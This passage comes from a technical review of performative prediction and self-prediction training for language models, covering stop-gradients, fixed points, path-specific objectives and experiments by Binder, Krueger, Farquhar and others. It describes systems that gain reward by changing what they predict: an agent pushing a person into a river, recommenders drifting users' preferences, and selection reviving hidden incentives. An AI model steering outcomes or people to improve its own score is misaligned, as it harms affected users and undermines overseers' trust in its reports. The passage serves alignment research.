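The distance therefore shrinks if $|f'(p^*)| < 1$, and the process converges to $p^*$ if it starts near enough. If the slope of $f$ stays below some constant less than 1 in absolute value everywhere, there is exactly one fixed point and retraining reaches it from any start. The slope in the refusal example is 0.5, so each round halved the gap.

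A stop-gradient with a small step size takes many small steps in the same direction. For the Brier score, each step is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 2\eta\,\big(f(p_t)-p_t\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the refusal model's forecast goes from 0.9 to 0.87 and then to 0.843. Small steps also help when behavior moves against the forecast. If $f$ has a slope of −1.5 at the fixed point, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but small enough steps converge.

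Some responses to a forecast prevent retraining from ever converging. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise. There is no fixed point, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Joint Scoring Rules* has a medical version, in which a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Gradient descent would make the forecast fluctuate around the threshold. A predictor that optimized its score jointly would report exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die, which is clearly worse than a fluctuating forecast.

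For models with many weights, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data move when the weights move, $\beta$ bounds how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. For the Brier score of a single probability, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so this is again the condition that the slope is below 1.

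The theorem requires $\gamma$ to be positive, which means the loss must curve upward in every direction in weight space. The losses of large neural networks don't do this. Retraining can fail to converge when the requirement isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues give a loss without curvature for which retraining jumps between two extremes, however weak the influence is. So there is no general guarantee that refreshing a language model's snapshots will converge. It may well converge in practice, but trainers have to check by eliciting the behavior again.

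Newer results drop the conditions on how outcomes respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes retraining as a classical method that fits each new model to all the outcomes seen so far. If the trainers keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each use, the mixture approaches stability, even if $f$ jumps. The result still needs a curved loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that the existence of such mixtures also follows directly from the minimax theorem of game theory.

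In the example without a fixed point, fitting all past outcomes brings the forecast close to one half, while the outcome keeps switching between certain and impossible. The forecasts are right on average across versions, and no single forecast would do better against the same outcomes, but each version is badly wrong about what it will do. An accurate average is therefore a poor substitute for a fixed point for someone who wants to know how one particular model behaves.

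### Inside or outside the expectation

Whether training leads to a fixed point or to the joint optimum depends on the place of one symbol. Write $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the model takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The two candidates for the gradient are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[\nabla_p S(p,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[S(p,y)\big]$$

The gradient taken inside the expectation contains only the prediction term. In the refusal example, this term averages to zero at the fixed point 0.6, because a refusal pushes the forecast up by 0.8 60% of the time and any other response pushes it down by 1.2 the other 40%. The gradient taken outside the expectation also contains the behavior term, and it equals 0.1 at the same point.

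Fine-tuning on recorded outcomes uses the gradient inside. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, estimate the gradient outside, because the rewards they sample reflect every effect of an output.

Suppose the refusal model forecasts a 50% chance of refusing half the time and 70% the other half, and acts after reading its forecast. The expected loss is 0.25 when it forecasts 50% and 0.23 when it forecasts 70%. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the 70% forecast more common, then keeps pushing forecasts toward 100%. Refusals rise to 80%, even though the trainers rewarded only the forecasts.

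Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system will also find the joint optimum if it learns to estimate the score of each possible forecast and then picks the forecast with the highest estimated score. In the refusal example, it would learn that the loss is $0.3 - 0.1p$ and report 1.

Trainers can keep reinforcement learning and still get the gradient inside the expectation. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest borrowing from decoupled approval, a method that draws the action to be judged independently of the action taken. For self-prediction, the model would make two independent forecasts. It would read and act on the first, and the trainers would score only the second against what it did. In the example, the first forecast is 50% or 70%, so the model refuses 60% of the time on average whatever the second forecast is. Second forecasts of 50% and 70% then have the same expected loss, 0.25,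 so training no longer favors the higher one.

If the model acts in a separate context and the reward goes only to the forecast, this precaution is unnecessary, because the sampled forecast can't affect the action used to score it.

### Several fixed points, and selection among runs

In the bank example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, Oesterheld and colleagues use the function

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

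Its slopes at the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so retraining moves away from 60%. If it starts at 59% it ends at 10%, and if it starts at 61% it ends at 90%. A joint optimizer would instead predict a run on the bank with certainty, and the actual probability would then be 94.6%.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer that the starting point determine which fixed point a predictor reaches, rather than the predictor choosing one that improves its score, since an accident of initialization at least isn't optimizing for anything. They add that such a predictor is safer if a unique safe fixed point exists, or if randomly chosen fixed points are likely to be safe. For self-prediction, this dependence on the starting point means that two runs with the same data and method could produce models that behave very differently and both forecast themselves perfectly.

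A fixed point also needn't be good by any other measure. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always efficiently find a randomized predictor that stays calibrated however outcomes respond to it. But such a predictor may explain none of the variation in outcomes, and may even have the highest possible loss. Suppose $f(p) = p$, so that forecasting an event with probability $p$ makes its probability $p$. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has a loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have no loss. Perdomo counts this against accuracy as a goal for social predictions, where the purpose may be to steer people toward better outcomes. In self-prediction training, the stop-gradient is meant to keep the model from lowering its loss by changing the behavior it predicts.

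Choosing among training runs can bring the incentive back, just as choosing among saved versions can. Suppose the trainers try several learning rates and training methods and keep the run with the lowest loss against current behavior. In the refusal example, a run that blocks the gradient correctly ends with a loss of 0.24, but the trainers keep a run in which a coding error let the gradient through, because its loss is 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this problem for any search over training methods that uses the accumulated score. Even if every run blocks the gradient correctly, the trainers will choose one that ends at a fixed point of 5%, with a loss of 0.0475, over one that ends at 30%, with a loss of 0.21.

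For the Brier score, trainers could compare runs by the squared gap between forecast and re-elicited behavior instead of by the whole loss. The honest run then has the lower score, 0 against 0.04. This probably doesn't remove the selection completely, since nearly constant behavior is easier to forecast.

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a predictor can come to optimize its effect on outcomes even though no gradient ran through those outcomes, including selection. The model might also search for forecasts with a high expected score itself, or it might generalize badly from historical data to a setting where it has influence. Finally, developers might build powerful models without gradient-based training. A stop-gradient controls what training rewards, but it can't guarantee that the trained model will pursue only that.

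### The same cut in a causal diagram

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) arrives at the same operation from causal theory. It represents a system as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects, and special symbols mark the agent's decision and its reward. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward.

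A model's forecast of its own behavior can affect its score directly or by changing the behavior being predicted. Farquhar and colleagues would train on a path-specific objective, which counts only the direct effect. To compute it, the trainers score the forecast against the behavior that would have followed from some default forecast.

They propose three ways of finding that replacement:

- simulate what would have happened under a trusted default policy
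- use a rule for how the variable normally develops
- hold the variable at its starting value

A frozen snapshot is one way to hold the behavior at its starting value. Decoupled approval uses the current policy as the default and replaces the behavior with a fresh sample from it. If the replacement depends on the choice being scored, even indirectly, the incentive returns.

In a small test of such an agent, the goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The short path gives a reward of 10 and the long path gives 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained as though the person always stayed on the path takes the long one, because pushing gains it nothing. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent does take the short path. It responds to changes in the person's position without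 trying to cause them, much as a self-predicting model should learn about changes in its behavior without producing them.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in a content-recommendation simulation from Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the drift of users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the remaining side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues consider an open problem to prove.

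Another difficulty they raise is that when effects unfold over several time steps, experiments alone can't measure the effect along a single path without a simulator or further assumptions. This matters less for self-prediction, because trainers of a language model can usually rerun the saved model in the same situation.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal that an oracle report a set of probabilities also determines which fixed point to choose. The construction starts with the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, and adds the probability that would result. It then repeatedly adds the probabilities that would result if readers acted on any part of the set so far, along with any limits needed. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest set this operation leaves unchanged, which is the set the oracle would report.

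If the answer must be an interval, it is often easy to compute. Suppose the refusal model refuses 40% of the time when it has made no forecast. Applying $f$ repeatedly gives 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on toward 0.6, so the reported interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, the interval runs from the rate without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. This holds if $f$ is continuous and never decreases, and if any reaction to an announced range is one that some single value in the range would also produce.

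The rule can also leave out fixed points that readers might care about. In Heitzig's example of a startup, announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success makes that the actual chance, and without an announcement the chance is 40%. The smallest set contains 10% but not 80% or 90%. A version of the rule that treats the fixed points more equally gives the whole range from 10% to 90%, which is not very informative. Somebody has to choose between the versions, but they can do so publicly and in advance.

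To train such a system, Heitzig would have a network predict the outcome of each hypothetical report, score its predictions in the ordinary way, and use separate code to search for the set. The proposal still needs a stop-gradient, because no gradient may flow back through the result of that search. How to estimate reactions to reports that nobody has made is an open question for forecasts about the world. Estimating them should be easier for self-prediction, because trainers can put any forecast in a model's context and observe what the model does.

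## Experiments on small networks with and without a blocked gradient

Researchers can train a small network with and without blocking the gradient through the predicted quantity, and compare the results. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and a few papers from 2026 extend them. In most of them, the network predicts activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. These experiments give an idea of how strong the behavior term can be when nothing blocks it. They are not evidence about what language models say they would do, because those self-predictions concern sampled text rather than activations, which training can adjust smoothly.

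### Classifiers that predict their own activations

Premakumar and colleagues gave ordinary classifiers a second task. Besides sorting its inputs into classes, each network had to output the activations of one or more of its own layers. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ is the list of $n$ activations, $\hat a$ is the network's prediction of them, and the two weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each task. They left the gradient open through both $\hat a$ and $a$.

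| Task | Network | What it predicted | Values of $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | The hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| Small color photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, plus a hidden layer of 2,000 units | The added layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Positive or negative movie reviews (IMDB) | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100, 500 |

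The researchers trained each version ten times and measured complexity in two ways. One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a weight near zero contributes little. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. It is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Before measuring, they removed the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure.

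Both measures were lower with self-prediction on all three tasks. The RLCT also generally fell further as $w_s$ rose, which Premakumar and colleagues call a dose-response relationship. The spread of the weights followed this pattern less closely, and on CIFAR-10 it did not fall steadily as $w_s$ rose. Premakumar and colleagues plot the reductions without giving numerical values, so the evidence is better for the direction of the effect than for its size. The RLCT estimates also depend on sampling settings that they chose partly by looking at loss curves.

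The effect on classification was mostly small. Accuracy on the digits stayed close to the baseline of nearly 100%, except in the networks with 64 or 128 hidden units at the two highest values of $w_s$. Those networks failed to learn the digits properly, and their RLCT values were anomalous. Accuracy on the movie reviews improved slightly.

Premakumar and colleagues take these results as strong support for the self-simplification hypothesis. They speculate that such networks would also be easier for other agents to predict, and so better at cooperating. The hypothesis is plausible, but they measured simplicity rather than predictability. They don't report how accurately the networks predicted their own activations, or whether those activations would have been easier for a separate predictor to predict.

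Later work has built on the idea more than it has tested this explanation. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), for example, has a network predict how altering part of its structure would affect its function, instead of predicting its current activations.

### Does a direct link explain the result?

In the digit networks, the predicted layer feeds straight into the output layer, so the prediction is $\hat a = Wa + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are the output weights and biases used for self-prediction. If $W$ were the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ were zero, the output layer would copy the activations. The self-prediction loss would then be zero and would create no pressure to simplify anything.

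The online post *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* examines this possibility. It reports that $W$ moves toward the identity during training but that the difference $E = W - I$ does not go to zero. It also reports similar effects when the network predicted earlier layers, whose activations the output layer can't copy directly.

A reader asked why training would stop before reaching the identity, since the classification outputs have their own weights and aren't harmed if the other outputs copy. The team replied that gradient descent finds local optima, and gave the gradient for $W$ (leaving out the bias) as $2EAA^\top$, where $A$ contains the activations for many inputs. This answer seems incomplete because, for fixed activations, the loss has no bad local optima in $W$. The gradient vanishes only when $EA = 0$, which means that the copy is perfect on every input in the data.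 $E$ can still be nonzero in directions that the activations never take, and it shrinks slowly in directions where they are small, so a nonzero $E$ doesn't show that the network failed to learn to copy.

Another reader suggested that the network might always predict zero while training shrinks the activations toward zero. This would be a penalty on large activations, with no self-model involved. The team agreed that their loss resembles such a penalty, but argued that it also depends on how the activations vary together. They said they would compare the two. One of their results fits poorly with pure shrinkage. A network with smaller activations would normally need larger output weights to produce the same class scores, but the distribution of those weights had narrowed.

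A single unit shows what a stop-gradient would change. Suppose its activation is $a = 2$ and the network predicts it as $wa$ with $w = 0.5$. The prediction and the squared error are then both 1.

| What the trainers block | Slope of the loss in $w$ | Slope of the loss in $a$ | Effect of a training step on $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | +1 | Shrinks |
| The target | −4 | −1 | Grows |
| The target and the predictor's input | −4 | 0 | No change |

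In every row, training improves the prediction by raising $w$. With the gradient open, training also shrinks the activation, because the prediction is too low and a smaller target reduces the error. Blocking the target removes that incentive, but the activation is also the input to the prediction, so training now increases it to raise the prediction. This side effect of shared weights works here in the opposite direction to the incentive. When both routes are blocked, training changes the prediction head but not the rest of the network.

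Premakumar and colleagues did not run a version with the gradient through the target blocked. If such networks became just as simple, the incentive to have predictable activations could not be the main cause, but if the simplification disappeared, the gradient through the target would be responsible. Comparing against networks trained with only a penalty on activation size would show whether self-prediction adds anything to ordinary regularization.

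### Blocking the target in vision and control

Research on image recognition has a cleaner comparison, although its purpose was to learn useful features rather than self-knowledge. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a method that makes two randomly altered versions of an image and passes both through the same network, called an encoder. A small added network, the predictor, is trained to turn the output for one version into the output for the other. A stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing back through the output that serves as the target. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the prediction and target point in the same direction.

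Chen and He trained the encoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the labels. To test what it had learned, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, which reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly reached −1, the lowest possible value, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing. The encoder was now producing the same output for every image, so its predictions were perfect even though its outputs carried no information about the images.

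But the stop-gradient was not enough by itself. Accuracy was also 0.1% when Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor. In SimSiam, each version of the image serves as the target for the other, so the loss has two halves, and each half blocks the gradient through one of the two outputs. Without a predictor, the gradients from the two halves add up to exactly half of what the gradient would be with no stop-gradient. Trainers who use a model's outputs as both predictions and targets therefore can't assume that a stop-gradient in each part of the loss removes the incentive from the whole loss.

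Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, found a slower version of the same failure in classifiers whose labels are trainable vectors. Such a classifier can reach zero loss by mapping every image and every label to one point. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training data rose quickly and then declined, even as the loss kept falling. When they added a stop-gradient and a linear prediction layer on MNIST, accuracy stayed high and the labels stayed apart, though the loss no longer fell as low. This comparison covers one run of 200 passes over the data, and they caution that occasional collapses remain possible.

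In their simplified mathematical model, collapse occurs only if some examples can't be classified consistently. If they all can, moving the labels together gains nothing, because the pressure to collapse comes from error that better predictions can't remove, like the $p(1-p)$ term in the Brier example.

Reinforcement learning agents often predict their own future representations as an extra task, and leaving the gradient open does harm there too. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) tried letting gradients through the target, which allows the encoder to make its representations more predictable, and performance dropped drastically. The usual remedy is to take the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which lags behind the current one. But when the agents trained on randomly altered images, they did best with targets from the current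 encoder, as long as the gradient was blocked. So the lag was not needed to prevent collapse in that setting.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that representations can't collapse if training blocks the gradient through the target and keeps the predictor optimal. In a small simulation, representations began to collapse when either condition was missing. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) extends the proof to settings where an agent's actions matter and the agent sees only part of its environment. Both proofs assume linear models.

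A lower prediction error can be misleading if the target has also become less informative, as happened in a recent robotics experiment. The robot model in *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) learns partly by predicting how its own encoder will represent a later camera view, with targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Removing the copy cut the prediction error from 0.245 to 0.166. But the effective rank of the representations, roughly the number of independent directions they use, fell from 61.28 to 13.95, and success on a set of simulated tasks fell from 77.45% to 66.82%. Because the comparison removes the whole copy, it doesn't isolate the effect of blocking the gradient.

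The effect is not always visible. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) trained small agents to find food and avoid predators, and had some of them predict their own internal states five steps ahead. In a changing environment, agents with this self-prediction module and two other self-monitoring modules ate 0.90 items of food per death, compared with 1.03 for agents without the modules. Xie suggests that self-prediction may have pulled the shared weights away from what was useful for acting. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14, with 20 runs of each kind), and self-prediction had a weight of only 0.05 in the loss.

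Some of the added modules also produced nearly constant outputs. Xie's explanation is that the agent learned to ignore the signals because they repeated information it already had, though the result could look like a network making itself predictable.

### Selection around a short-sighted learner

Blocking the gradient removes one way that training can reward changes to the target. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection among learners could introduce another. They call a change that a learner causes in its own data auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive for such a change is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if training can lead the learner to act on it.

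The experiments use two very simple environments, called unit tests. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both have an average of zero, so the best predictions are zero. But if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the first number fully predictable in the next round. The gradient of the current error doesn't include that later benefit, so a learner that follows only this gradient isn't trained to raise its second prediction above 0.5.

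The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect.

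With ordinary gradient training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes their learning rates. The inner training stayed short-sighted, but many learners failed, making second predictions above 0.5 in the first test and cooperating in the second test. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between selections.

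Selection can favor learners that pursue later rewards because it compares results after several rounds of learning. Yet learners failed even when selection happened after every round and used only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between an agent's actions in successive rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it gets 0, while an established defector gets −0.5. An agent that has just switched to defecting gets 0.5, but only once. Selection therefore tends to keep the cooperators, even though no calculation includes future rewards.

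To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agent by reinforcement learning on its total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

Correlation could also reveal the incentive without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a Q-learning agent set to ignore future rewards. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still learned to cooperate most of the time, because it had mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting. To get this result, they had to choose the starting conditions, including an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without these conditions, the agent always learned to defect, so the experiment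 shows only that this kind of cooperation is possible.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between several copies of the environment. A learner that gives up some performance to make its environment easier then leaves the benefit to the next learner. Selection compares the learners with each other, so it no longer favors the one that made the environment easier.

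In both unit tests, swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation in every run.

It failed in the content-recommendation simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used, in which a system predicts which news articles users will click. In the simulation, users' interests drift by design, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy, produced accurate systems sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than about 60% accurate, so only fairly capable learners exploited the incentive.

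Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce this change, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The copies of the environment start with the same users but develop differently, so a system that has adapted to one copy can be wrong about the next.

Context swapping has a more basic limitation when applied to self-prediction. Moving a recommender separates it from the users it has altered, but a language model's behavior is in its weights and moves with it. A model that has become more predictable therefore still benefits from this in a fresh context. To select among several versions of a model, trainers would instead have to score every version's forecasts against a common record made before the versions diverged.

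## Fine-tuning language models on frozen records of their own behavior

The simplest way to improve a language model's written predictions of its own behavior is to record that behavior, freeze the record, and fine-tune the model to give answers that match it. Because the record is fixed, the model can't improve the match by changing its behavior, so any change in behavior is a side effect of the training.

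### From a saved model to training examples

Trainers first run a snapshot of the model on many prompts and save its replies. Then they pick a property that a program can extract from each reply, and they write a question about it. For example, if the snapshot continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", they quote the list and ask for the second character of the model's response. The correct answer is "o". They fine-tune the model on thousands of these question-answer pairs and test it on prompts left out of the training.

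Researchers can compare the trained model's predictions with what the snapshot did on the new prompts, or with what the trained model itself does when run on them. Only the second comparison shows how well the trained model predicts itself.

### Predicting a property of one reply

Later experiments mostly follow the design of Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned each of their models on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. They collected the replies at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. The models had to predict without first writing out their reasoning.

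| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Even after training, they could not predict some properties, such as the third word of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

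A model could improve this much just by learning from the examples how it tends to answer. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. In the other direction, Llama predicted GPT-4o's behavior with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

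Binder and colleagues noticed that self-prediction training slightly shifted Llama's behavior, so they ran the trained Llama again and used its new replies to train GPT-4o. This should have favored GPT-4o, because it learned from the behavior being tested, while Llama had learned from its own behavior before the shift.

The trained models also learned information that the labels did not contain. Each label gave only the model's most likely answer, not how likely the alternatives were. Yet the models' predictions were much better calibrated after training when Binder and colleagues sampled replies at random and compared how often each answer occurred with how often the model predicted it. On one task, Llama's average deviation fell from 23.0 to 8.7, while a second model trained on Llama's behavior only got down to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

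Binder and colleagues speculate that the model simulates itself, meaning it would compute the reply internally, as if it had received only the quoted prompt, and then extract the requested property. In the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a member of the team argued that the task can't be just a rephrasing of the original question, since the models did poorly before fine-tuning. A reader proposed a simpler explanation than self-simulation, that fine-tuning teaches the model to treat the hypothetical question as a rephrasing. The team answered that they never ask for the model's output itself, only for some property of it. The two accounts seem closer than the exchange suggests, because in both the model uses its ordinary policy to produce the forecast, so the forecast should track changes in the policy.

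Binder and colleagues tested this by changing the behavior of a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behavior. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the data. They then asked it to predict its behavior on new prompts where that behavior had changed. Its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

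The difference varied by property. Of the predictions about whether the chosen answer took a certain ethical stance, 76.0% matched the new behavior and 24.0% the old. Of those about the third character of the reply, only 24.9% matched the new behavior and 18.3% the old. Results for GPT-4 were similar to those for GPT-4o, but those for GPT-3.5 were weaker.

A model trained on an outdated record can therefore still make useful predictions after its policy changes if it has learned to base them on its current policy, but not if it has memorized facts about its behavior.

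### Checking whether the behavior became easier to predict

Training on the record could still make the behavior more predictable as a side effect. Part of the gain from 32.6% to 49.4% would then come from the questions becoming easier.

Binder and colleagues controlled for this by resampling the test prompts so that the answers of the untrained and trained models had similar entropy, a measure of how evenly a model's answers are spread over the possibilities. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if every answer is equally common. The results held on the resampled prompts.

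This rules out the explanation that the trained model had simply narrowed its range of answers. The model could still be following simple rules that produce varied answers. For example, a model that always repeats the last item of a list gives different answers to different lists, but anyone who knows the rule can predict them. Binder and colleagues answer that a capable second model would learn such a rule too, so the first model would have no advantage in predicting itself. This is a good defense of the first model's advantage, but part of the gain in self-prediction from before to after training could still come from behavior that had become more regular.

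### Three kinds of record

A developer usually wants to know how a model tends to behave across many situations, and one character of one reply is little evidence of that. Blandfort and Pawar had found that untrained models were poor at forecasting such tendencies, so they tried to teach this skill by fine-tuning adapters for four open-weight models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Blandfort and Pawar took their questions from a collection that Anthropic had generated with language models, sorted into 151 categories of behavior. Answering "yes" affirms the behavior in some questions, and answering "no" affirms it in others. The acquiescence gap is how much more often a model affirms the behavior when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". A model that affirms a behavior 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has a gap of 0.3. Blandfort and Pawar chose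 this measure because the gaps barely correlate across models, so general knowledge about AI assistants shouldn't help much in predicting them. Such knowledge would help in predicting the plain rate of saying "yes", which is similar from model to model.

They built three sets of training data, which differ in what the model has to state about itself.

| Training data | What the prompt contains | What the model must state | Example of a label |
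|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | Several questions of one kind | How many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes" | 83 |
| Deviations | Several questions of one kind | How many more or fewer times it would say "yes" than a typical model | −17 |
| Single replies | One prompt | A property of its next reply, such as the second word | The word itself |

The deviation labels are computed by subtracting the average rate of a group of other models from the rate of the model in training. This removes what the models have in common, so the labels reflect only how the model in training differs from the others. The single-reply data has 30,000 examples and follows the method of Binder and colleagues.

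### Drift, and two answer keys for one prediction

After training each model on rates, Blandfort and Pawar tested it on 40 categories left out of the training data. They scored its predictions of the gap by correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. They also measured the trained model's behavior again, which showed directly how much it had drifted.

| Model, from least to most drift | Drift in the gap | Predictions and own behavior, before training | Predictions and the snapshot's record, after training | Predictions and re-elicited behavior, after training |
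|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

The heading for the snapshot comparison is an interpretation. Blandfort and Pawar call this column "Tuned vs. target" and define it only in the caption, which describes how close "tuned self-prediction" gets to the training target and then adds "tuned vs. base behavior". The natural reading is that the column compares the trained model's predictions with the behavior of the original model, which supplied the labels. The wording could also mean a comparison between the old and new behavior, but then the caption's claim about predictions would have no numbers to support it.

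The table doesn't support the claim that predictions fit the training target better when the behavior moves less. DeepSeek drifted least of the four models, but its predictions fit the target worst, at 0.713. Qwen drifted more than twice as much as Gemma, and its predictions fit slightly better. Four models would be too few to establish such a pattern even if the table showed one.

The paper's narrower claim, that a model's two scores after training are closer the less it drifted, does hold. The scores differ by 0.006 for DeepSeek, 0.007 for Gemma, 0.098 for Qwen and 0.198 for Llama, which is also their order from least to most drift. This pattern is nearly guaranteed, since two answer keys that barely differ must give similar scores. The size of the difference is a poor guide to how accurate the predictions are. DeepSeek's two scores are nearly equal, as are Gemma's, but both of DeepSeek's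 are more than 0.2 lower than Gemma's.

Blandfort and Pawar also write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. But if the column means what it seems to mean, Llama's predictions fit its new behavior much better than its old behavior, even though it trained only on records of the old. Their description suits Qwen, whose predictions fit the old behavior better (0.949 against 0.851). They measured the trained Llama on a subsample of 100 items, and the resulting noise, if anything, lowers its score against re-elicited behavior and probably makes its drift look somewhat larger than it is.

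Llama's predictions could have come to match its new behavior in at least two ways. They may draw on its policy and have changed along with it, as the altered GPT-4o's did. Or learning to state a certain rate of saying "yes" may have also made Llama say "yes" at about that rate. To find out, trainers could fine-tune a copy on deliberately false rates and see whether its behavior moved toward them. Until someone runs this test, Llama's 0.934 could reflect either self-knowledge or a partly self-fulfilling prediction.

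It is also unclear how much of the drift comes from self-prediction itself. Almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, and this fine-tuning also trained the models to answer with bare numbers. Training on the same prompts with shuffled numbers would give a baseline for the drift.

Drift does not seem to be the price of learning, though. DeepSeek improved by far the most, from −0.173 to 0.719, and drifted least.

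Correlation can fail to detect outdated predictions. If training raised every gap by 0.2, predictions that matched the old record perfectly would still have a correlation of 1 with the new behavior, although each would be 0.2 too low. A developer who needs the actual rates should also look at the average size of the errors.

### Subtracting the gain of an outside predictor

Blandfort and Pawar also tested the trained models on benchmarks unrelated to the training questions. The clearest gains came on DiscrimEval, which tests whether a model's decisions about people depend on demographic details such as age or race. Models trained on rates became better at describing their own behavior on this benchmark.

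For comparison, Blandfort and Pawar used an outside predictor, which forecasts a model's behavior using only the average measured behavior of other models. Fine-tuning a model does not change the others, so if this forecast becomes more accurate, the model's own behavior must have become more typical. They subtracted the outside predictor's gain from the gain in self-prediction and treated the remainder as specific to the model.

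The last column of the table shows whether the same DiscrimEval results passed a filter, used elsewhere in the paper, that drops measurements of behavior too noisy to score.

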